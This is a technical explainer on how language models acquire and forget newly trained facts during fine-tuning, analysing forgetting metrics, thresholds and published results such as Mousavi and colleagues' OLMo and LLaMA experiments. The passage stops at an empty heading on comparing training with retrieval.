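# How language models lose newly learned facts as fine-tuning continues

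## Training new facts into a language model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen body of text, after it has already learned from a very large one. One use is to teach the model facts it lacks, such as the contents of a company's internal documents or events that came after its original training. The model often loses these new facts as fine-tuning continues. It may answer a question about one of them correctly after two passes over the text, get it wrong a pass or two later, and then get it right again, while the standard measure of training progress improves throughout. Researchers now track individual facts during training to find out when the model loses each one, what replaces it, and whether any of it remains in the model.

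### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain question answering using only this process. Given the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" followed by "A:", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers and many pages about Darwin. When "Charles" is added to the text and the model is run again, "Darwin" gets the highest probability. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model), and doesn't look anything up in a list of authors. A model "knows" a fact if its weights make the right words likely after the right question, so anything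 that changes the weights can change the answer.

Training is what sets the weights. At each position in a real text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over a stretch of T tokens the loss is the average:

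L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(correct next token)

A procedure called gradient descent then works out which direction to change each weight to lower this average, and moves all the weights a small step at once. This is one update, and it normally uses a small batch of text rather than the whole collection. A full pass over the collection is an epoch, and fine-tuning on a small collection usually runs for several. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained models for ten epochs on 9,171 Wikipedia articles, two segments of text at a time. Each epoch took thousands of updates, only a few of which used text from any given article.

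Papers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model does as well as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens each time. When Mousavi and colleagues trained OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, its perplexity fell from 8.28 after the second epoch to 7.65 after the tenth, which means the probability it gave the typical correct token rose from about 12% to about 13%. The average loss covers every token in the collection, and very few of those tokens carry a new fact, so perplexity can improve while the model gets worse at recalling particular facts. This happened with OLMo, which learned, lost and relearned facts about individual people and places as its perplexity fell.

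### Documents, question-answer pairs and LoRA

The simplest way to fine-tune is continual pre-training, which Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on the new data as though it came at the end of the original data. The model trains on documents, and every token counts towards the loss. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses pairs of a prompt and a response, and only the response counts. If the prompt asks who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and in which field, the loss covers "Marie Curie; Physics" but not the question.

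Continual pre-training teaches a model to continue articles, but its knowledge of facts is usually tested with questions, and a model can get good at continuing an article without being able to answer questions about it. Mousavi and colleagues trained on articles alone and tested with questions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained on prompts and responses, so their training was more like their test.

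Either kind of fine-tuning can change all the weights of a model or only a small added set. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes the second course. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to the frozen one:

W = W₀ + BA

Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts all of its nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 instead trains two smaller matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, which together have about 131,000 numbers. The pair is called an adapter and is small enough to store separately and swap in and out.

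Freezing the original weights does not by itself protect old knowledge. Every input passes through the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter, W₀ + BA, so an adapter trained on one fact also affects answers to questions about all the others. O'Neill and colleagues also add BA permanently to W₀ after each fact, then train a fresh adapter for the next fact on the changed weights.

### Why not leave the facts in the prompt?

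A fact can also reach a model through its prompt, without training. A user pastes in a document, or a search system retrieves it, and the model answers from that text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that no weights change, so whatever the model learned from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Prompts also have a maximum length, and without caching the model must process the whole document again for each question.

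*Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares putting a document in the prompt with training it into the weights. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered questions about five collections of documents, including patient records, research papers and corporate earnings reports. Its average score was 73.6 with the right document in the prompt, 64.5 with the document in a LoRA adapter, 59.8 after full fine-tuning and 24.9 with no document. Training added a good deal of knowledge to the weights, but the model scored at least nine points higher with the document in the prompt. After training, though, each question takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to read the document. A document of medical notes in this test ran to over 11,000 tokens, which the model has to read for every question if they are in the prompt.

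If anything, those scores overstate how well the weights store facts, since each adapter was trained on one document and the test supplied the right adapter. When Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the LoRA adapters of three retrieved documents, the score on technical-support questions fell from 57.4 with one adapter to 23.5. A single adapter trained on all the documents together reached 40.0. Mousavi and colleagues found a similar gap with OLMo. On the less common people and places in their data, the best trained version scored 42%, while the original model scored 61% with the correct article in its prompt.

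Where facts can be supplied in the prompt, doing so gives more accurate answers than training them into the weights. The reasons to train are to use less compute per question and to handle collections too large for a prompt, but they are weak reasons if the model soon loses the facts. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, describes a trade-off between retrieval, which keeps knowledge outside the model, and training, which writes it into weights shared with everything else the model has learned and so risks forgetting and conflicts between old and new knowledge.

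### Where "catastrophic forgetting" comes from

Researchers knew that neural networks could lose learned facts during further training well before large language models existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks trained on items in sequence and then tested on their memory of them.

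French compares forgetting in networks with forgetting in people, using an experiment by Barnes and Underwood. Their subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects forgot the first pairs gradually, whereas the networks' memory of them collapsed, which is why the networks' forgetting is called "catastrophic".

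Both papers suggested that forgetting occurs because the network uses the same weights for every item. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to examples it hasn't seen, so the sharing can't simply be removed. This is part of the wider stability-plasticity problem, which is how a system can change enough to learn something new without losing what it has already learned.

In their 1989 experiment, McCloskey and Cohen stopped training on the ones when they started on the twos. O'Neill and colleagues similarly train on each fact in turn and never return to it. But fine-tuning over several epochs repeats every document, so a fact forgotten in the fourth epoch is trained again in the fifth. Forgetting is more surprising under those conditions, and harder to attribute to a lack of repetition.

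### Three losses under one name

Writers on language models use "catastrophic forgetting" for at least three different things, which need not occur together.

This report is mainly about the loss of facts learned earlier in the same fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues could isolate this loss because they invented their facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model cannot have learned these facts in its original training. Before any fine-tuning, it answered 4% of questions about such facts correctly, and 91% with the fact in its prompt, under a lenient marking scheme that accepts any answer containing the fact. If the model answers a Zorvathine question correctly after training on that fact, but fails it after training on ten more, it has lost something it learned during this fine-tuning.

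**Loss of facts from pre-training.** *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tracks a model's recall of facts from pre-training while the model trains on new ones. In one experiment, the new facts are about invented people, and recall of the old facts collapses while the model can still recall almost none of the new ones.

**Loss of general skills.** Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean a loss of general skills, which they measure with tests of school mathematics, programming, instruction following and broad knowledge. They found no such loss with LoRA adapters of any size they tested, but two other studies that used LoRA did find losses. O'Neill and colleagues saw the average score on 100 unrelated questions fall from 81.0% to 62.3% after they added twenty facts. Mousavi and colleagues saw OLMo's score on tests of social reasoning and general knowledge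 fall from 64% to 54% within two epochs. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained each adapter on a single document, teaching it to reproduce the predictions the model makes when that document is in its context. This is probably milder than merging twenty adapters, as O'Neill and colleagues did, or training on thousands of raw articles, as Mousavi and colleagues did. That may explain the disagreement, though the three studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

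Loss of skills is easy to tell from loss of facts, but experiments often mix the loss of facts a model already knew with the loss of facts it has just learned. Mousavi and colleagues chose 100 people and places, half from among the most common in OLMo's original training text and half from among less common ones, and trained OLMo and two LLaMA models on newer versions of the Wikipedia articles. Before the first update, OLMo already answered well on 17 of the 100, the larger LLaMA model (8 billion weights) on 36, and the smaller (1 billion) on 12. If OLMo loses one of its original 17 in the sixth epoch, the count of forgotten entities rises by one, just as it does when OLMo loses an entity it learned in the second epoch. The totals are therefore good evidence that knowledge is unstable during this kind of training, but much weaker evidence about how long a new fact survives.

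### One fact, epoch by epoch

Suppose the page on Zorvathine is in a collection of a few thousand documents, and training goes through the collection four times, in a different order each time. After each epoch, someone asks the model what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C, and the model gives its most likely answer. The question is not in the collection. The probabilities below are invented, but they illustrate the pattern discussed here.

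Before training, the model treats Zorvathine like any other metal, giving "it stays solid" a probability of 0.80 and "it melts" 0.02. In the first epoch, training on the page once raises the probability of "melts" after the page's wording. Some of this gain carries over to the question, where "melts" reaches 0.25 by the end of the epoch, but the model's answer is still wrong.

In the second epoch, the page happens to come late, with few other documents after it. The probability of "melts" reaches 0.55, "stays solid" drops to 0.35, and the model answers correctly. In the third epoch, the page comes early, and hundreds of other documents follow it, several of them about ordinary metals in cold weather. Each update makes its own document's text more likely, regardless of how it affects the model's answer about Zorvathine. "Melts" falls to 0.40 and "stays solid" rises to 0.45, so the model answers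 incorrectly, even though no document contradicted the page. In the fourth epoch, the page appears again, "melts" rises to 0.60, and the model gives the correct answer again.

The average loss fell in all four epochs because the model was getting better at predicting everything else in the collection. After the third epoch, "melts" was twenty times as probable as at the start, but a researcher who tested the model only then would have concluded that training had failed to teach the fact.

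## What counts as learning or forgetting an entity

In the Zorvathine example, the fact counted as learned if the model answered one question correctly. Experiments on real documents usually track entities, such as people or cities, that each have a page of facts. A model can answer correctly about some of those facts and not others, so researchers need a rule for when an entity counts as learned. How often a model is counted as forgetting an entity depends a good deal on that rule.

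### Ten questions and a cut-off

For each of their 100 people and places, Mousavi and colleagues prepared ten probes, which are fixed questions that test a fact and are not used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted twenty questions per entity from its Wikipedia page, with answers of five words or fewer, and the researchers cut these to ten by hand. Some are about current facts, such as who holds an office now. Others are about a named period or a link to another person or place, and some are rewordings of one another.

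Each answer gets a score called ROUGE-1 recall, which is the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The entity's recall is the average over its ten probes. Writing r(t) for the recall after epoch t, the model knows the entity if r(t) is at least 60%. Comparing each epoch with the one before gives three kinds of event:

- Acquisition: r(t−1) is below 60% and r(t) is at least 60%.
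- Retention: both are at least 60%.
- Forgetting: r(t−1) is at least 60% and r(t) is below 60%.

An acquisition followed by a forgetting event is an acquisition-forgetting cycle, and one entity can go through several.

Mousavi and colleagues chose 60% because six right answers out of ten is a strict majority. But a 60% average is only sure to mean six right answers if every answer scores 0 or 1, and ROUGE gives partial credit. Four answers that score 100%, four that score 50% and two that score 0 also average 60%. A wrong answer can also score 50%. If the reference answer is "Felipe VI of Spain" and the model answers "Juan Carlos I of Spain", it gets 50% for the words "of" and "Spain".

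### Counting gains and losses

Let A, R and F be the numbers of acquisitions, retentions and forgetting events between two checks. Every entity the model knows now is either new or kept, and every entity it knew before is either kept or lost, so:

known now = A + R

known at the previous check = R + F

change in the total = A − F

The turnover is A + F, the number of entities that changed state. One row from the OLMo results shows why it matters. Between the first and second epochs of ordinary LoRA training, the 100 entities divided like this:

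| | Known after epoch 2 | Not known after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known after epoch 1 | 24 (retention) | 3 (forgetting) |
| Not known after epoch 1 | 3 (acquisition) | 70 |

The model knew 27 entities at each check, but six entities changed state between the two checks. From the totals alone, the model could have lost anywhere from 0 to 27 entities.

The same holds for ordinary test scores. As *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out, the change in accuracy is the number of questions gained minus the number lost, divided by the size of the test, so retention can't be calculated from it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that gains and losses of facts shouldn't be averaged together, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. It counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right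 changes separately, each as a share of the whole test. *Self-Preservation* instead divides the losses by the number of questions the model got right at the start. The three lost entities above are 3% of the whole test but 11% of the initially correct answers, so comparing forgetting rates across papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to learn or forget an entity. If two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions at random, 25% of the answers will count as forgotten, because the first classifier gets half of them right and the second gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the forgetting caused by guessing. On a four-option test with 50% accuracy before and after, their formula subtracts 8.3 percentage points. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, guessing actually accounts for 12.5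 points, so the correction can be too small. Guessing matters less with open questions like those of Mousavi and colleagues, because a random answer is rarely right.

Retention covers only two consecutive checks, so if the model retains 24 entities in one epoch and 20 in a later one, those 20 need not be among the 24. A researcher has to follow the same entities across all the checks to find out how long a fact lasts.

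### An entity at the threshold

Suppose an entity has five probes the model always gets right, three it always gets wrong, and two it gets right half the time. The results on those last two are independent of each other and from one check to the next. The entity's expected recall stays at 60%.

To reach six right answers, the model must answer at least one of the two uncertain probes correctly. It misses both with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25, so the entity counts as known with probability 0.75. A forgetting event is a check where the entity counts as known followed by one where it doesn't, which has probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Ten checks allow nine comparisons, so the entity shows 9 × 0.1875, or about 1.7, forgetting events on average. It shows about as many acquisitions, even though the model's knowledge has not changed on average. About 92% of such entities would show at least one forgetting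 event.

Twenty entities like this among the 100 would add nearly four forgetting events to every epoch. For OLMo with ordinary LoRA, Mousavi and colleagues report between three and seven per epoch. Entities flickering across the threshold could therefore account for a fair part of the turnover, depending on how many are near 60%. They can't account for a continuing fall in the number of learned entities, because these crossings produce equal numbers of gains and losses.

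Mousavi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. The same weights therefore give the same answer every time, so the flicker wouldn't come from random sampling. "Half the time" means at half of the checks. The weights changed between checks, and even a tiny change can switch the model's output if two answers are almost tied.

Treating answers as independent across probes and epochs is a simplification, and dropping it can raise or lower the expected number of forgetting events. If the two uncertain probes are rewordings of one question and are always right or wrong together, the entity counts as known half the time and the expected number rises to 2.25. If an answer tends to stay the same from one epoch to the next, which seems likely as training slows down, the number falls.

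### Separating flicker from forgetting

The most direct remedy is to record each probe's margin as well as whether the answer is right. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. It is positive when the model answers correctly, and its size measures how far the model is from switching between a right and a wrong answer. In the Zorvathine example, the margin was −3.7 before training, +0.45 after the second epoch and −0.12 after the third, so the third epoch undid only about a seventh of the gain.

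*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) says that a model loses a fact when training raises some rival answer, relative to the correct one, by more than the margin. A fact with a margin of 0.1 can therefore be lost after a very small change, while one with a margin of 3 can survive a much larger change. Margins are easiest to use when the possible answers are fixed in advance, as in Su and Zhang's *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026), which gave each fact four candidates. With an open question, the correct answer's probability may be split among several wordings ("it melts", "it turns to liquid"), and the margin of any one wording will then look too small.

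Using two thresholds takes less work. A researcher could count an entity as known once its recall reaches 70%, and as lost only when it drops below 50%. The recall of the flickering entity is always 50%, 60% or 70%, so it would become known once and never be counted as lost. But an entity whose recall fell permanently from 70% to 50% wouldn't be counted as lost either.

Repeating the training run also helps. Su and Zhang trained from the same starting weights up to 32 times per condition, changing only the order of the data, and counted how often the model lost each fact. A loss in every run is unlikely to be due to a near-tie, while a loss in eight of 32 runs shows that data order mattered. Few groups can afford that many runs of a large model, but Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, suggest measuring the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single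 run instead. They trained 20 models with one billion weights each, ten differing in their random starting weights and ten in the order of the data, and found that across benchmarks the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the variation between runs. On one science test, a model's score ranged over 1.7 points within its final 30 checkpoints. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints removes some of this noise.

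Counting forgetting events comes from work on image classifiers by Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. They recorded an event whenever a network's label for a training image changed from correct to wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 31% of the training images were never forgotten once learned, in any of five runs. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, the figure was 92%. Researchers still use these counts to decide which training examples they can drop, as *Data Pruning* (2026) describes.

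Toneva and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain their counts. The number of events per image correlated at 89% between runs with different random seeds. This correlation doesn't rule out chance, since an image that is nearly tied between two labels might flip often in every run. The margins are more convincing evidence, because the images the network forgot most often were also the ones it got wrong by the widest margins, whereas near-ties would produce narrow margins.

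They then ran a control without learning, in which they shuffled the real network's weight changes at each step and applied them to a copy that had started from the same random weights. The copy forgot images at most twice, and usually less than once. But a network learns very little from shuffled updates alone, so it has little to forget.

Another reason shuffling would be a poor control for a language model is that random changes would understate the flicker. When Su and Zhang nudged a model's weights in random directions, the margins moved by less than the computation's numerical noise, whereas real training moves them a great deal. A better control would be to train the model for the same number of updates on text with no new facts, such as articles from its original training, and count how many entities change state.

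### Answers that are hard to score

A model can learn a fact and still fail the probe because of the probe's format. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes training facts into a model with 27 billion weights, using a plain question-and-answer layout. The model scored 0.78 on reworded questions in that layout, but 0.30 when the questions went through its chat template, which adds the markers used in ordinary conversations. It scored 0.80 with the facts in its prompt. Most cut-offs would count the facts as learned when tested in the plain layout but not when tested through the chat template.

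Mousavi and colleagues trained on plain articles and tested with instructions. If training gradually makes a model worse at following instructions, its recall score will fall even if it keeps every fact. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models specialised for programming, which might answer a question about a US president and then continue into computer code. Extra words after the answer don't lower word recall. However, Mousavi and colleagues stopped each answer after 25 tokens, so a model that starts with a long preamble may be cut off before it gives the answer.

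Whether a model counts as having learned a fact also depends on how strictly researchers mark its answers. O'Neill and colleagues ask whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The reply "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes their lenient marking because it contains the fact, but fails their strict marking, which requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. After training on one repeated sentence, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking.

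The 60% rule can also miss the loss of new facts, because it measures knowledge of the entity as a whole, most of which may be old. Suppose a new version of an article names a new mayor, and two of the ten probes depend on this. The model gives the new name after one epoch and goes back to the old one after the next. If it answers the other eight probes correctly both times, its recall falls from 100% to 80%, which counts as retention, although it has lost everything the new version added. If it answers only five of the others correctly, its recall falls from 70% to 50%, and the same change counts as forgetting. To measure the new facts, researchers would have to score those probes separately and note whether each wrong answer is the old one or something else.

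Sometimes the wrong answer belongs to another new fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* analyses a simplified model of how networks store facts, in which the only competing answers that training strengthens on average are those it has just taught. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't distinguish an answer borrowed from another fact from a blank. Borrowing can also make a model appear to have learned more facts than it has. For an analysis of the models' internal workings, Mousavi and colleagues listed the heads of state of 16 countries, three of which have Charles III as the correct answer. A model that had learned about England and then gave his name for every country would also get credit for Canada and Scotland.

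If the model loses an entity it knew before training, such as one of OLMo's original 17, and then recovers it, the recovery counts as an acquisition, although the model learned the entity long before. *InstructReplay* (2026) corrects for earlier knowledge by subtracting the number of questions the model answered correctly before training from the number it answered correctly after, then dividing by the total number of questions. If a model goes from 40 correct answers to 200 out of 512, its acquisition is 31%. But this is again a net figure. If the model lost 20 of its original 40 correct answers, it gained 180 new ones rather than 160. Labelling each entity as known or unknown before training, and counting the two groups separately, avoids this problem.

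### Perplexity and tests of entity memory

Perplexity can't replace this bookkeeping, because OLMo's perplexity kept improving while the model lost facts. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, found that perplexity can miss forgetting even when the training text changes. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on about 13 billion tokens from one general text collection and then on about 49 billion from another. Its perplexity on text from the first collection fell during the second stage, although forgetting that collection should have raised it. The share of next tokens it predicted correctly wavered slightly at the switch and then improved.

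They blame the common words and simple text that dominate both measures, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If five tokens in a 1,000-token article carry new facts, and the probability of each drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the average loss rises by 5 × ln(10) / 1,000, or about 0.012. If the other 995 tokens become just 2% more probable, that lowers the average loss by about 0.020, so perplexity improves even though the model has lost all five facts.

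Liao and colleagues proposed two entity-focused measures, M_ex and M_in. For M_ex, the model reads the 32 tokens before an entity's name and generates the next 32, scoring 1 if the name appears anywhere in them. Given "The Mona Lisa, painted by", it can generate "a man called Leonardo da Vinci" and still score 1. For M_in, the model reads 32 tokens ending with the entity's name and continues the text. Its score is the share of generated tokens that match the original text at the same position.

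Both measures fell sharply when the second stage began and recovered little. M_ex seems better, because M_in has some of the same weakness as perplexity. In one illustration, the original text calls the Amazon rainforest "the Earth's lungs" and the model writes "the Moon's lungs". This output scores 0.8 on M_in, although the one word that matters is wrong.

Some of the fall in M_ex may come from how they chose the test passages. They kept only those on which the model scored 1 at the end of the first stage, so the average started at 100% and could only go down. If the model gets each passage right at three checks out of four, as with the flickering entity, the average for passages selected this way would drop to 75% at the next check and stay there. Their results roughly follow this pattern. Choosing the passages at one checkpoint and taking the starting score from another, still within the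 first stage, would show how much of the drop is real. Some of it surely is, because in a separate experiment they trained a model on selected passages for several epochs, and its scores on them fell once ordinary training resumed, even though the new text came from the same source.

### First events and repeated events

Another approach borrows from medical statistics, where researchers plot the time until a patient's first relapse. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a model on 800 pairs of a medical term and its code, and recorded the first epoch at which it gave each code correctly. If S(t) is the estimated share of pairs it has not yet got right by epoch t, the acquisition curve is:

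F(t) = 1 − S(t)

This works well for comparing how fast a model learns different facts, and it properly accounts for facts the model hasn't learned when training stops. But the curve can never fall, because a pair counts as acquired once the model has given the correct code, even if the model gets it wrong at every later check. The 71.9% that the curve reached after 20 epochs is the share of pairs the model had got right at least once. The share it could still answer at the end may have been lower.

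Flicker makes the difference much larger. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each fact right at any check, independently of the other checks, then after 20 checks it will have gotten about 88% of the facts right at least once, while still getting only 10% right at any given check.

A curve of first losses has the same limitation. Su and Zhang count a fact as forgotten if its margin drops below zero at any check, so a fact that recovers ten updates later counts the same as one that never recovers. This works for their question of whether a fact stays learned for a whole run, but studying cycles of learning and forgetting requires recording every gain and loss.

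Plotting the share of facts the model has ever known alongside the share it knows now would show how much it has lost as the gap between the two. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this gap for benchmark questions, finding that between 6.4% and 56.1% were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last. This figure grows with the number of checkpoints, since each one gives the model another chance to answer correctly by luck.

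### How often to check

A researcher who tests only at the end of each epoch misses any change that reverses before the next test. An entity that the model learns and loses again between two tests appears unchanged, and one that it loses and relearns appears to have been retained throughout. Counts from occasional tests are therefore lower bounds on the number of real changes.

The order of the documents also affects how many forgetting events are counted. Suppose a fact stays recallable for half an epoch after the model trains on its page, and the pages come in a new random order every epoch. The model then loses the fact before its next exposure about seven times out of eight. But the fact is recallable at the end of an epoch only if its page came in the second half, so only a quarter of the comparisons between consecutive end-of-epoch checks show a forgetting event. If the pages come in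 the same order every epoch, no comparison shows one. The model seems to retain every fact from the second half of the collection and never to learn those from the first half, although it learns and loses all of them once per epoch.

More frequent checks detect more of these cycles, but also more flicker. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, or 110 per epoch. If the flickering entity were tested at every checkpoint, and its two uncertain probes were independent each time, it would show about 20 forgetting events per epoch instead of fewer than one. The true number would be lower because checkpoints that close together have similar weights. Even so, forgetting events per epoch aren't comparable between studies that check at different rates.

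Timing the checks by when the model last saw the fact may be more useful than checking at the end of each epoch, which comes after a long gap for some entities and a short one for others. Toneva and colleagues tested each image just before the network trained on it again, when the network had gone longest without it. Gottesman and colleagues also recorded which entities appear in the text of each update, so a researcher with their models can look up when an entity last appeared in training and compare the model's recall of it at the checkpoints before and after.

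## Repeated learning and forgetting over epochs of training

Mousavi and colleagues tested three models at the end of every epoch and concluded that models don't accumulate facts when fine-tuned on documents. In their account, a model learns facts in the early epochs and later updates overwrite them, while the loss keeps falling. Their counts support only part of this. OLMo ended up knowing fewer entities than it started with, but neither LLaMA model declined as far, and OLMo gained and lost entities about as often in a run where it learned almost nothing.

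### Ten epochs on 9,171 articles

Mousavi and colleagues designed the experiment to make the new facts easy to learn. They chose their 100 people and places from Dolma, the open text collection originally used to train OLMo. For each one, they took its own Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mention it most, removed duplicates, and replaced all 9,171 remaining pages with their January 2025 versions. OLMo had been trained on older versions of these pages, so much of the content wasn't new to it, and an unfamiliar style or subject can't explain a failure to learn the updated pages.

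They trained with LoRA at rank 64 on only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. For OLMo, this comes to about 33.6 million trained parameters, or half a percent of the model. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to whichever value gave the lower perplexity, the measure they went on to criticise. A different rate might have been better for recall.

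After each epoch, the models answered the 1,000 probes and 1,500 multiple-choice questions on social reasoning and general knowledge. The paper prints the results for the even-numbered epochs. With plain LoRA they were:

| | Before | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, perplexity | – | 8.28 | 8.05 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| OLMo 7B, average recall | 41% | 45% | 41% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
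| LLaMA 8B, perplexity | – | 7.16 | 6.54 | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.56 |
| LLaMA 8B, average recall | 52% | 52% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| LLaMA 1B, perplexity | – | 11.66 | 11.06 | 10.73 | 10.49 | 10.30 |
| LLaMA 1B, average recall | 30% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Perplexity improved at every check, regardless of how recall changed. OLMo's recall rose by four points and then fell to six points below where it began. LLaMA 8B's recall hardly changed, while LLaMA 1B's rose by ten points and stayed there. The paper's claim that continued training "reliably pushes the model past its acquisition window into degradation" fits the results for OLMo but not for LLaMA 1B.

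LLaMA 1B kept forgetting some entities and learning others while its average recall stayed level. Recall was 40% at epochs 4, 6, 8 and 10, but at those epochs the model had forgotten five, five, six and five entities, respectively, since the previous epoch.

OLMo had 17 known entities before training and 27, 27, 27, 25, 27, 21, 21, 17, 16 and 13 after epochs 1 to 10. The count never rose above its level after the first epoch. Between epochs 9 and 10, OLMo lost seven of its 16 known entities and gained four. The paper doesn't print the counts for odd-numbered epochs, so they are calculated here by adding the entities retained and forgotten at the next check. The same method gives 23 known entities for LLaMA 1B at epoch 7, which matches the number in the paper's comparison with retrieval.

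### Five training strategies

Plain LoRA was one of five strategies. The other four each add something to it:

- Entity tags mark the beginning and end of each name in the text, to help the model connect different ways of referring to the same thing.
- A curriculum leaves out an entity's pages if the model knew the entity after the previous epoch, and brings them back if the model forgets it.
- A step-wise penalty discourages the model's predictions from moving away from those it made at the end of the previous epoch.
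- An original-model penalty discourages them from moving away from those it made before any training.

Both penalties add a term to the loss:

L = L(next token) + λ · KL(reference model ‖ current model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the current model's probabilities for the next token differ from the reference model's. The weight λ is 1 for the step-wise penalty and 10 for the original-model penalty.

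The table gives the number of entities OLMo knew after each epoch, calculated from the published counts as before:

| | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 17 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Entity tags | 17 | 25 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Curriculum | 17 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
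| Step-wise penalty | 17 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 31 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Original-model penalty | 17 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The step-wise penalty worked best, with recall reaching 49% at epoch 2. The paper lists no forgetting events for it at epochs 2 and 4, but the number of recalled entities fell from 33 to 28 in between, so OLMo must have lost at least five during epoch 3. After that, the penalty slowed the decline but didn't stop it. This is as expected, because the penalty limits movement within an epoch, and small movements can add up over ten epochs.

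The original-model penalty prevents that drift, but it also prevented nearly all learning. OLMo's recall stayed between 41% and 43%, and its perplexity fell only from 9.26 to 9.16. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell by two points, compared with eight under plain LoRA.

LLaMA 8B with the step-wise penalty is an exception to the general decline, and its window for learning, if it had one, came at the end of training. By the same calculation, it had 35 known entities at epoch 7, one fewer than before training, and then 44, 43 and 44 in the last three epochs. It acquired 12 of those in epoch 8 alone.

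The curriculum also tests whether a fact needs repeating to stay known, because it withdraws an entity's pages once the model knows the entity. Withdrawing the pages made no clear difference to forgetting. In total over the listed checks, the three models forgot 70 of 346 known entities under the curriculum (20%) and 86 of 394 under plain LoRA (22%). The entities still appear on other entities' pages, which may have been enough to keep them known. Or much of the forgetting in both runs may have come from entities near the 60% threshold, which would cross it with or without their pages.

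### A hundred epochs on a hundred pages

To test whether ten epochs were too few, Mousavi and colleagues trained LLaMA 1B for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages, which contain the answers to all the probes. Perplexity fell quickly and levelled off. Recall rose from 30% before training to a peak of 37–38% at epochs 3 to 5, and later settled at 20–23%. The multiple-choice score fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs and never recovered.

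They take this as evidence that new facts are learned briefly and then overwritten. But losing every new fact would only bring the model back to 30%. To fall to 20–23%, it must also have stopped giving answers it could give before training, either because it lost old facts or because it got worse at answering questions in general.

The run shows that repetition alone doesn't make facts last. Repetition may even do harm when there are few pages to repeat, since the same model still had 40% recall after ten epochs on the full collection. The other 9,071 pages state some of the same facts in different words, and they may also have kept the model from memorising the exact wording of a few articles. A run on the full collection for 100 epochs would help separate these explanations.

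### Training compared with retrieval

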